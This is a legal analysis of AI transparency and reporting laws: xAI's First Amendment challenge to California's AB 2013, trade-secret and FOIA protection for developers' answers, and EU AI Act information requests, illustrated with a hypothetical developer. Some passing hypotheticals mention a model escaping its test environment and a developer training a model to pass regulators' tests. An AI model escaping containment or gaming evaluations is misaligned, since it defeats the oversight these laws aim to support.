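xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, brought the first challenge to an AI transparency law on First Amendment grounds. It sued on December 29, 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 took effect. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering at least twelve topics. These include where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work.

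xAI made three constitutional claims, which IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* identifies as coming under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. It said the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague. On the last point, Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports its argument that AB 2013 does not explain which systems and datasets are covered or how much detail a summary needs.

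On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, so none of the three claims has stopped it from taking effect. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. xAI cited a legislative analysis to argue that California's real aim was to root out certain biases in training data. Bernal noted that the cited passage reported a supporter's testimony and that nothing in the law required developers to discuss bias.

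He leaned toward seeing the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the law was far from misleading advertising, the original subject of *Zauderer*. He thought it was too early to decide whether AB 2013 demanded more than necessary. As Sokhansanj and Arnold point out, he also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later in the case.

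xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where several groups filed briefs in July. If the judges follow the November climate ruling, California's position should be fairly strong, since a summary of training data gives past facts about the developer's own product, much as a Scope 1 report gives past facts about its own emissions.

### Are AI reporting laws safe from this challenge?

The best defense of these laws starts with the fact that they mostly require information about a product from the only company that has it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that developers control what the public knows about AI systems and that transparency laws let people make informed decisions. The institute usually defends free speech against the government, so its support for a compulsory disclosure law deserves attention. It holds that governments should have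 substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed another brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the coalition argues that xAI has shown no concrete burden and that disclosure is the lightest form of regulation. If courts forbid it, legislators worried about AI will have to choose between doing nothing and imposing controls. A group of AI researchers and two nonprofits add that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

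xAI and the Chamber of Commerce hold the opposite view. xAI says that customers care how well a product performs, not how the company built it, as the National Law Review reports. If that is right, a technical disclosure has little to do with any sale and should not count as commercial speech. The Chamber called the climate reports "judgment-laden" speech on a contested issue, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025).

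The Chamber's argument is stronger against SB 53 than xAI's is against AB 2013. A developer that publishes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments has to discuss a danger that the state has defined, that has never happened, and that some experts consider remote or imaginary. California could not make X describe its decisions in the state's categories of objectionable speech, and a developer could say that "catastrophic risk" is a similar state-defined category.

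That comparison goes too far in one respect, because hate speech and disinformation are kinds of expression, and a state that makes companies report on them may be trying to suppress them. Deaths from a pathogen are not expression, so requiring reports about them carries much less risk of censorship. This distinction seems to be the best answer to *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, but it does not fully answer the climate ruling, since floods and heat waves are not expression either.

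Supporters of transparency also fear that xAI could win broadly. In Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On*, people behind the LASST brief warn that xAI's First Amendment argument would show companies how to challenge every state AI transparency law. An xAI victory would damage SB 53, because a court that struck down a requirement to disclose plain facts about training data would be very unlikely to uphold one to make judgments about catastrophic risk. If xAI lost, the ruling would settle much less, since AB 2013 requires no judgments about risk.

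### Four statements from Larkfield

Suppose a state requires Larkfield to publish four statements about Lark 2, which it sells, and Lark 3, which it has not trained. Under the Ninth Circuit's rulings so far, a challenge might go like this:

| Required statement | Closest ruling | Probable test | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lark 2 solved 34 of the 100 problems in our hacking test." | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Intermediate or *Zauderer* | The law stands |
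| "This is our safety policy." | *X Corp.*, on existing policies | Intermediate or *Zauderer* | The law probably stands |
| "We judge the risk of catastrophe from Lark 2 to be low." | *NetChoice* and SB 261 | Disputed | Uncertain |
| "We expect Lark 3 to find unknown software flaws without human help." | SB 261 | Probably strict | The law probably fails |

The test score is a past fact about a product on the market. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to an Oregon law requiring drug-price reports. The court classed the reports as commercial speech because they gave economic information about particular drugs available for purchase (opinion reprinted in a Supreme Court petition by the drug industry group PhRMA, 2026). A score for a model that Larkfield uses only internally would fit that description less well, but the state could argue that the score matters to Larkfield's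 investors, as Scope 1 emissions do.

A score can also convey the judgment of whoever designed the test. If the state required Larkfield to publish a score for "political bias" on the state's own questions, the number would be accurate but would still convey the state's view of what bias is. This is much less of a problem for a test of whether the model can break into a computer.

A requirement to publish a safety policy is easy to defend if Larkfield already has one. SB 53 goes further, because a large developer without a framework must write one that covers subjects listed in the law. An executive who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated would still have to publish thresholds for it. The state could answer that making developers plan for serious accidents regulates conduct, and that publication only shows the public the plan. That answer is fairly convincing because Larkfield chooses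 its own precautions and can say in the same document that it considers catastrophe unlikely.

### Fact or opinion

The low-risk judgment is harder to classify as fact or opinion. An engineer who certifies that a bridge can safely carry 40 tons has never seen it fail, so she is using professional judgment to make a prediction. Nobody would normally call her certificate political expression. Larkfield's judgment also concerns its own product and physical harm. It doesn't require the company to take a moral position, since almost everyone agrees that a model should not help kill 50 people.

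An engineer who certifies a bridge works with known materials and an accepted method for calculating loads. AI evaluators have no comparable method for estimating catastrophic risk, so "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. In this respect, a judgment that the risk is low is more like the glyphosate warning than the bridge certificate.

The forecast about Lark 3 has the same difficulty, and it concerns a model that does not exist yet. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie disclosures to products and how developers build or use them. A public forecast about an untrained model does not meet either condition very well.

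A government lawyer could still defend the forecast requirement in two ways. First, the subject is technical. Larkfield would be extrapolating from its own models over a year or so, whereas SB 261 required companies to predict what legislatures, courts and the public would do. Legal Newsline reports that opponents objected to guessing at the effect of government responses and customers' reactions decades into the future. Second, Lark 3 may account for much of what investors are paying for, so a forecast of its abilities bears on the sale of shares more directly than most climate forecasts do. Both arguments are respectable, but the Ninth Circuit rejected SB 261 even though that law was also supposed to inform investors.

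The Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) suggests a way to separate the facts from the opinion. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion.

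*Omnicare* did not concern compelled speech, but its distinction between fact and opinion is useful here. Whether Larkfield holds an opinion, and on what evidence, are matters of fact. A law could require Larkfield to report that it ran six tests, what Lark 2 scored on each, who reviewed the results, and what risk rating its safety team gave the model. The company would be describing a decision it had already made, without having to endorse the rating as true.

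This would make the low-risk judgment about as easy to defend as the safety policy, provided Larkfield had already made that judgment. For Lark 3, the law could require Larkfield to report the planned amount of computation and the scores of earlier models, and leave the extrapolation to officials.

### Reports that only officials read

Much of what governments want developers to report would stay confidential, which makes the compelled speech argument look weaker. Nobody outside the agency would see the report, so the company would not have to spread a message it dislikes or answer for it in public.

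In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to giving the SEC confidential information about its holdings. The court stressed that the SEC, not the public, was the manager's only audience. The decision is a helpful precedent for federal requests to AI developers, but an imperfect one, because a list of shares is plainly factual and the court considered securities regulation a special field.

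The Ninth Circuit gave confidentiality much less weight in *NetChoice*. California argued that companies would give their assessments only to the attorney general, who would keep them confidential. The court replied that confidentiality did not explain why the First Amendment would be irrelevant to a requirement to create the assessments. It cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision that stopped California from collecting the names of charities' major donors, even though the state had promised to keep them confidential. That case concerned freedom of association, but it shows that disclosure to the government alone can raise a First Amendment problem.

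Secrecy may make a law harder to classify as regulating commercial speech. Bernal put AB 2013 in that category because the public could use the summaries it requires to compare products. A state could not use the same reasoning for SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk, which are confidential and so don't help customers or investors. It would have to argue that the summaries are ordinary information for a regulator, similar to a tax return.

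That argument should succeed for facts. If every confidential report faced strict scrutiny, companies could challenge much ordinary regulation, including the accident reports that airlines and chemical plants file, and courts have shown no interest in allowing that. For judgments and forecasts, the argument is less certain to succeed in California, where *NetChoice* applies, than in Washington. But even under strict scrutiny, confidentiality would help the government argue that it had chosen a narrow way to get the information.

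### An existing forecast and a new one

How the government asks for information matters as much as who will see it. Suppose Larkfield's head of research has written a memo estimating a 20 percent chance that Lark 3 will be able to find software flaws unaided. If an agency subpoenas the memo, Larkfield has to hand it over, but the law did not make her write it or tell her what to conclude.

The Supreme Court made a similar distinction about self-incrimination in *Fisher v. United States* (1976). It held that the contents of existing tax papers were not compelled testimony, because nobody had forced anyone to write them. The case is only an analogy, since the First Amendment has its own rules, but it is a good one and fits the Ninth Circuit's concern in *NetChoice* about making companies create an assessment. Larkfield could still resist the subpoena if officials wanted the memo as punishment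 for criticism, or if the memo revealed protected associations.

If no memo exists and the agency orders Larkfield to state a probability, someone has to form a view and express it to the government. Larkfield would then have a real compelled-speech claim, even if its answer stayed confidential. The claim would be weaker if the agency asked only for a calculation, such as how much computation the planned run will use, because the answer follows from a budget and the speed of the chips.

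An agency can lower the legal risk by demanding only existing forecasts, but that discourages companies from writing any. The sample request that Larkfield attach its latest written estimate, or give a range of dates or explain why it could not, handles both problems reasonably well. A company with no written estimate may decline to make a forecast, and "we have no reliable method for estimating this" is a statement about its own knowledge that it can make truthfully. If the agency removed that option and fined Larkfield for not giving a date, the company would have its strongest grounds for a First Amendment suit.

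## Protecting trade secrets and sensitive answers

If Larkfield has to hand over its memo about Lark 3, its next concern is who else will read it. American law protects confidential answers fairly well from publication. It does much less to stop one agency from using what a company told another, and the threat of prosecution won't deter a foreign intelligence service from stealing those answers.

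### What a developer could lose

A company that patents a method can stop others from using it even though anyone may read the patent, but trade secret rights last only while the information stays secret.

Suppose Larkfield has found a training method that halves the computation a model needs. The method would save $500 million on a $1 billion training run. MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told the Commerce Department that better algorithms were halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned Larkfield's method would gain roughly eight months of progress.

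A launch date stops being valuable to rivals once the model launches, but security details stay dangerous until the company changes its defenses. A thief who knew where Larkfield stores Lark 2's weights, and which employees can copy them, might be able to steal the model. MIRI compares the most important algorithmic secrets to weapons designs, because foreign governments may try to steal them.

Developers also want to hide results that are merely embarrassing. A test showing that Lark 2 gives dangerous answers could cost Larkfield sales, but it wouldn't help a rival build anything. Embarrassment is a weaker reason for secrecy, especially if customers are at risk.

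### Why the combined answers are more sensitive

An agency that questions every leading developer collects information that no single company has, including which company is ahead, whose security is weakest, and which training methods several companies tried and abandoned. A foreign government that obtained this information could use it to choose which company to break into and which research to skip.

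A single file of all the developers' answers is also easier to steal than every developer's separate records. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of losing its secrets to hackers in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all five lose them is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If an agency holds all five sets of answers and has only a 5 percent (one in 20) chance of a breach, that is also the chance that a thief gets everything the companies reported.

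In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the Secretary of Commerce. The next year, her department proposed that developers email their quarterly notices. The department called the information "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register and asked for advice on storing it.

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) recommended encrypting the emails so that only authorized staff could read them, strictly limiting access, and issuing guidelines on sharing the answers inside and outside the bureau. CCIA (2024) asked for a safer method than email and for data minimization, which means collecting no more than the agency needs.

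MIRI warned that sensitivity should not become an excuse for weak reporting. It wanted officials to ask about new training techniques and unpublished breakthroughs, since important advances increasingly happen inside companies. Such questions conflict with data minimization, but officials can often ask about a method's effect instead of how it works. If Larkfield reported only that a new method had halved the computation it needed, officials would know to expect a stronger model than the size of the training run suggested. A thief who obtained the report would learn that such a method exists, which is useful, but would still have to work out the method.

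### Section 705(d) and the Trade Secrets Act

The Defense Production Act has its own confidentiality rule. Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing information obtained under section 705 if the President considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Commerce Department promised to apply this protection to everything companies submitted under its 2024 proposal, so Larkfield would not have had to mark each page.

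The rule does not apply if the President determines that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An administration that thought the public needed a warning about Lark 3 could use this exception, and a court would probably be reluctant to second-guess the President's determination. Section 705(d) also protects only information obtained under section 705. If Larkfield gave the same test results to the department's AI testing center under a voluntary agreement, it would have to rely on that agreement and on more general laws for confidentiality.

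The Trade Secrets Act, the main general law protecting this information, makes it a crime for employees of any federal agency to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless another law authorizes the disclosure. It covers official releases as well as leaks. A company cannot sue under the Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that it can ask a judge to set aside an agency's decision to release its information. A company like Larkfield must learn of the decision in time to challenge it, so a 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify companies before releasing their confidential commercial information.

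### Requests from journalists and rivals

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a reporter or one of Larkfield's competitors, can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company.

For decades, many courts treated information that a company had to submit as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because the harm to stores would be small. The Supreme Court rejected the requirement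 of competitive harm when it decided the case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, in 2019.

The justices reversed that decision, six to three. They held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. They did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. An agency that wants candid answers should therefore give this assurance in writing, and a developer should ask for it before sending anything.

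Larkfield's unpublished hacking scores would probably qualify. A score the company had already announced would not. There are two other limits:

- The information must be commercial. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that federal contractors' reports on the race and sex of their employees were not. A requester could make the same argument about a plain account of how a model escaped from a test, though the account would probably contain technical details that are commercial.
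- Under a 2016 amendment, an agency must reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Some courts have understood this to mean commercial harm to the company, which brings back part of the test that *Argus Leader* rejected.

FOIA also exempts information that another statute requires agencies to withhold. Section 705(d) probably qualifies, but Congress wrote it in 1950, 16 years before FOIA, and it doesn't mention public requests. CCIA asked the department to state explicitly that the reports would be exempt. Such a statement would help show that companies were assured of privacy, but only Congress can create a new exemption.

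California avoided most of these questions in SB 53 by exempting safety incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk, and whistleblower reports from its public-records law. A company doesn't have to prove that a report is confidential or that releasing it would harm the company. But the exemption also prevents journalists from using the public-records law to obtain incident reports that contain no secrets.

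New York's general public-records law protects trade secrets and other company information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. To protect information in the second category, a developer would have to show that injury, which federal law no longer requires in the same form. Protection can also change when one government shares a report with another. California may send incident reports to the federal government after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets, and FOIA would then govern the federal copy.

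### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the EPA to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this data and use it when considering other companies' applications.

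The Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them that way, and that disclosure can destroy their value even if the owner can still use the data. Monsanto's property was the advantage of being the only one to have the data. Whether the government had taken that property depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
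|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about disclosing safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | EPA could not disclose data that it and the company considered trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | EPA could publish most safety data | No |

The explicit promise of confidentiality in the middle period decided the case. The Trade Secrets Act was in force throughout, but seven justices held that it did not guarantee confidentiality, since Congress could authorize disclosure later. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. The Court also overturned an order that had stopped EPA from using the 1978 law. If the agency took Monsanto's property, the company could seek compensation afterwards, but it could not block the disclosure because it was a taking.

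Section 705(d) resembles the promise of the middle period, except that it allows publication if the President makes a required determination. If the Commerce Department published Larkfield's training method without that determination, Larkfield could argue that the government had broken its promise and claim the value of the secret. If the President had made the determination, the government would answer that the exception was in the statute when Larkfield submitted the data. A theft from the department's computers would probably not be a taking, because courts look for an authorized act by the government.

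Congress might try to avoid paying compensation by stating in a new AI law that officials will publish whatever they receive. That worked for pesticide data after 1978 because Monsanto chose to submit it in exchange for permission to sell a product, but a developer that answers a compulsory survey gets nothing in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary permission to sell raisins as a comparable benefit. In 2002, the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to give the state their ingredient lists for possible publication. The government would therefore risk owing Larkfield a large sum if a law made its training method public, though xAI's similar claim against California's training-data law has not succeeded so far.

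### Who else in government may use the answers

Laws against disclosure don't settle what officials may do with a developer's answer inside the government. Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing confidential information, but doesn't specify whether showing it to another agency counts as disclosure.

According to the notes in the U.S. Code, a paragraph of the section that Congress repealed in 1992 protected information collected under the price controls of the Korean War. It barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. A government lawyer could argue that Congress knew how to prohibit sharing between agencies and did not do so in the rest of the section. Larkfield's lawyer could reply that the paragraph shows that "disclosure" ordinarily includes sharing with other agencies.

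Current practice supports the government's position, at least on sharing information in connection with national defense. The department conducts its industrial surveys at the request of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies, and it adapts some questions to their needs. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, penalties for unlawful disclosure also apply to employees of the agency that receives the information.

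Those penalties wouldn't prevent agencies that see the answers from using them against the company without publishing them. Suppose Larkfield tells the Commerce Department how much Lark 3 will cost to train. A Pentagon official who saw the figure could use it to bargain for a lower price. If Larkfield described a weakness in its security, the Pentagon might exclude it from a contract, or the FTC might investigate its advertising.

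OpenAI, for example, tried to limit such uses in 2024 by asking the department to use the answers solely to ensure the availability of safe, reliable AI. Bullock thought officials might instead find new purposes for the answers as the technology advanced.

OpenAI's wording would have ruled out using the answers to bargain over prices or to punish a company for criticizing the government. It would have protected developers less from enforcement, since an agency that penalizes a developer for an unsafe model can say it is ensuring safe AI. The department could also remove a restriction in its own rule by amending the rule.

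In 2022, Congress set a clearer limit on how governments can use companies' reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governments generally may not take enforcement action against a company based on information they obtained solely through its report, but they can act on the same facts if they learn them another way. This seems like a good model for AI incident reports, because a company is less likely to regret being candid but doesn't gain immunity for what it did.

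A restriction on use can hinder other agencies' investigations, however. If officials read in Larkfield's answers that it had lied to customers, they might be unable to tell the FTC, which would then not know what to ask for. The protection may also be weak unless it covers the company's own copies. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the FTC demand a paper company's copies of its confidential census reports, although the Census Bureau could not have handed over the originals. Congress protected companies' copies of census reports the following year.

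The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let state attorneys general choose to receive developers' incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. They could then sue to enforce the reporting duties. The bill provides for secure transmission, but if all 50 attorneys general joined, 50 more offices would hold copies.

Trade secrets are harder to keep from Congress. FOIA's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from it, and courts have generally allowed agencies to give committees confidential business data. In a 1976 case, the D.C. Circuit let the FTC give a House subcommittee an oil company's estimates of its gas reserves, because sharing them with Congress was not the same as making them public. But the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company would have little remedy if a member revealed its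 secrets there.

A British official who received Larkfield's test results would not be subject to section 705(d), and American prosecutors would struggle to punish a leak in London. The confidentiality article in the EU's AI Act doesn't bind other governments either. An American agency should therefore have a written agreement on access, use and further sharing before it sends anything abroad. Often it could send only a conclusion, such as a warning about a type of cyberattack, without naming the developer or describing the model.

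### Safeguards and what they cost

An agency can reduce these risks by stating in its request how it will handle the answers, but each safeguard makes oversight harder or keeps information from the public.

| Safeguard | Benefit to the developer | Cost to officials | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection at the company's offices | The government has no copy to lose | They cannot easily compare companies or check a detail later | There may be no government record to request |
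| Need-to-know access | Fewer people can leak the answers | An expert in another office may miss a warning | Outside experts cannot check the officials' judgment |
| Publication of combined figures only | Readers cannot easily identify one company | They cannot use a company's own figures to explain a decision publicly | Customers cannot tell which model caused an incident |
| Deletion after a set date | Old answers cannot leak | They lose evidence and past forecasts | Journalists and historians lose the record |

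Inspection is best for the most dangerous details, such as where a company stores its weights. Section 705 already allows officials to inspect records and premises. It also lets a company keep its original records in their usual place if it provides a certified copy or formally agrees with the government on what they contain. Larkfield could use such an agreement to confirm that its training run took 2 × 10^26 operations without handing over the log.

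The FRONTIER Act would let large developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on the premises. Companies could abuse this, since an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to prove a complicated violation. The bill has a better rule for the government-licensed verification organizations that would assess the very largest developers. Restrictions on them would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting secrets, and their reports would have to describe any material limit on what they could see.

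MIRI proposed three levels of confidentiality for the information officials collect. The highest would cover algorithmic secrets, the location of weights and cybersecurity details. The middle level, which officials could share with selected agencies and trusted partners, would include results of tests for dangerous abilities. The lowest would cover general information that poses minimal risk if made public. This is more sensible than giving every answer the same protection, because officials who assess a hacking test rarely need to know where the weights are.

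Combined figures protect companies poorly when they cover only a few companies. Suppose the government announces that three developers used a total of 9 × 10^26 operations for their latest models. One of them, Larkfield, used 2 × 10^26, and a rival has announced that it used 4 × 10^26. Larkfield can subtract both figures from the total to learn that the third company used 3 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act would require annual reports to Congress and the President with anonymized, combined information about incidents. Officials would have to check whether a reader could work out the missing names, and in a year with only one or two incidents, they might have to leave out most of the useful information.

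Deletion dates should depend on how long the information stays useful. An agency could delete Larkfield's security details once it had finished checking them, but it would need to keep forecasts for several years to see how accurate they were. Federal agencies can destroy records only under a disposal schedule approved by the National Archives. An agency that promises deletion should identify the schedule in its request and make an exception for records that an investigation or lawsuit requires.

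The public has the strongest claim to information about dangers it already faces. In the 1978 pesticide law, Congress allowed the disclosure of health and safety data but protected manufacturing processes unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It also barred EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original company's consent. An AI law could similarly require publication of Lark 2's main test results and protect the method Larkfield used to train it. Some results would still have to stay secret, such as a test report that explained how to make a pathogen.

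The trial judge in *Monsanto* thought the public didn't need to see the company's data, because EPA's decision to register a pesticide was enough assurance. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that Congress should decide how much disclosure the public needs. The judge's argument would be weaker for Lark 2, because no American law requires an agency to find an AI model safe before a company sells it.

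## How the European Union's power to demand information is limited

If Larkfield sells Lark 2 in Europe, the European Commission can question the company under the AI Act even if it has no office there. Legislators wrote the Act for AI, so the Commission does not have to extend an older statute to cover it, as American officials did in 2023. Conditions in the Act still limit the Commission's power, and EU court rulings on how it investigates cartels and monopolies probably do too.

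### An Article 91 request, step by step

The Commission's AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", an optional conversation with the developer. If the Commission then wants answers it can enforce, it sends a request under Article 91. It can demand the documentation that the Act already requires developers to keep, such as descriptions of how they trained and tested a model. It can also demand additional information if this is necessary to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, part of its online guide to the Act, the request must state:

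- its legal basis
- its purpose
- the information required
- the deadline
- the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers

Suppose that on January 11, 2027, the Commission asks Larkfield for information about Lark 2's hacking tests, with answers due on February 12. On February 5 Larkfield's engineers realize the logs will take two weeks longer to compile. Larkfield can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission will consider whether a delay would harm its investigation. Outside lawyers may answer for Larkfield, but the company remains responsible for their mistakes.

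The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, while a developer with turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, far more than SB 53's maximum for a violation. Euractiv reported that companies would get a second request before a fine, but Article 101 does not require a second request.

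Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the developer at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The developer can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the danger is urgent and there appears to be an infringement. A developer could dispute this power because the Commission adopted the regulation under parts of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and a temporary ban seems to be more than a procedure. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Until a court decides,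 Larkfield should assume that a worrying answer to an information request could delay a release.

### Testing the model directly

If a developer's answers are not enough to show whether it is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets officials evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, without first finding the developer's answers insufficient. In both cases, they must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

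The implementing regulation allows access to the model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Officials can require the developer to turn off logging of their tests, which keeps the developer from training its next version to pass them. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider their links with the developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object that they are not independent.

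### Confidentiality under Article 78

Under Article 78, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU if that regulator has agreed to protect it adequately.

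Once formal proceedings begin, the Commission can require a developer to mark confidential passages and justify each claim of confidentiality. It may treat unmarked passages as public. If it rejects a claim, the developer has one week to object before the Commission can disclose the information.

The Commission could also use Larkfield's answers as evidence in a case against a rival. The rival's employees would see only redacted copies, but a few of its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the full documents under strict terms. The Commission can withhold a document even from them in exceptional circumstances, if disclosure would do more harm than good.

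### When the reasons are too vague

In 2011 the Commission sent the German company HeidelbergCement a 94-page questionnaire as part of an investigation into cement makers. It covered transactions in twelve countries over ten years. The company had twelve weeks to answer most of it and two weeks for questions about contacts and meetings. The Commission refused its request for 18 more weeks.

In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a European Commission demand for information because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. The Commission had said only that it suspected restrictions on imports, market-sharing, price coordination and related practices in cement "and related products markets". The Court reasoned that neither the company nor a court can tell whether information is necessary without knowing what the Commission suspects. The Commission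 could have been more precise, because it had inspected companies more than two years earlier and had sent several rounds of questions.

The questions did not make the purpose any clearer. The Court's adviser found it "extremely difficult to identify a connecting thread" between them, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Limits on EU information requests in competition investigations*. In *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016), the law firm Clifford Chance expected the ruling to restrain the Commission's informal requests as well.

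HeidelbergCement had also argued that it had no duty to prepare, process or evaluate information for the Commission. The judges did not rule on this because the Commission's vague reasons for its request were enough to decide the case. For AI forecasts, this question matters more than the vagueness of the reasons. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected the chipmaker Qualcomm's complaint about having to compile a great deal of data. But that data already existed, whereas a forecast would require a developer to estimate what an untrained model will be able to do.

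### When an answer would be an admission

EU law gives companies a limited right against self-incrimination, whereas US law gives them none. In 1989 the Court of Justice considered questions that the Commission had sent to Orkem, a French chemicals company it suspected of price-fixing. The Commission could ask when meetings took place and who attended, but it had also asked for details of "every step or concerted measure" that the companies had considered or taken to support their price initiatives. According to the summary *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the Court saw this as an attempt to make Orkem admit its part in price-fixing.

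The Court of Justice gave the same reasons that day in *Case 27/88* (1989), which concerned Solvay, another chemicals company. The Court explained that companies have no general right to refuse to give evidence against themselves, but the Commission may not force them to admit an infringement that it has to prove.

The protection does not cover existing documents. In *Commission of the European Communities v SGL Carbon AG* (2006), the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents even if the Commission can use them to prove an infringement.

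The Commission therefore could not make Larkfield answer "Why did you fail to assess the risk that Lark 2 would leave its test environment?" because the question assumes a violation. The Commission could ask what assessment Larkfield made before the test, when it did so, and who approved the assessment.

Even the properly worded question could bring Larkfield close to admitting a violation. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and document risks, so if Larkfield made no assessment, a truthful answer would reveal that it had not done so. Competition law has no similar duty, since companies do not have to write documents showing that they stayed out of a cartel. The Commission would say it had asked only for a fact. I would be surprised if judges let companies conceal that a required document does not exist, since officials could then hardly check any duty to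 keep records, but Orkem does not settle the point.

 

### When the search is too broad

In 2020 the Commission ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to hand over any of three managers' documents that contained certain phrases. According to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023), the phrases included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and refusal could cost the company €8 million a day. Meta objected that such common words would capture many irrelevant documents, some private.

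The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected Meta's challenge in 2023. According to lecture slides by Alessi (2026), the court treats a request as necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it determine whether an infringement had taken place. The judges also declined to assess the search terms as a whole, as Meta's appeal in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024) shows. A company that wants to narrow a search therefore has to challenge individual terms.

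Meta did win better protection for private information. After the company asked for emergency relief, the Commission agreed to examine documents containing sensitive personal data in a "virtual data room" with restricted access. In February 2026, Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended in a non-binding opinion that the Court reject Meta's appeals. *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports his view that judges cannot decide whether a request is necessary from the number of irrelevant documents alone.

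A developer is therefore unlikely to defeat a request by arguing that the search would produce too many files. If the Commission asked for three Larkfield managers' messages containing "sandbox" or "not safe", and explained that it was investigating an escape, a court would probably uphold the request.

### Which limits carry over to the AI Act

| Limit from competition law | Does it apply to Article 91? | What courts have yet to decide |
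|---|---|---|
| The purpose must be precise | Almost certainly | How precise it must be if officials suspect no violation |
| A company need not admit a violation | Very probably | Whether it must reveal that a required document does not exist |
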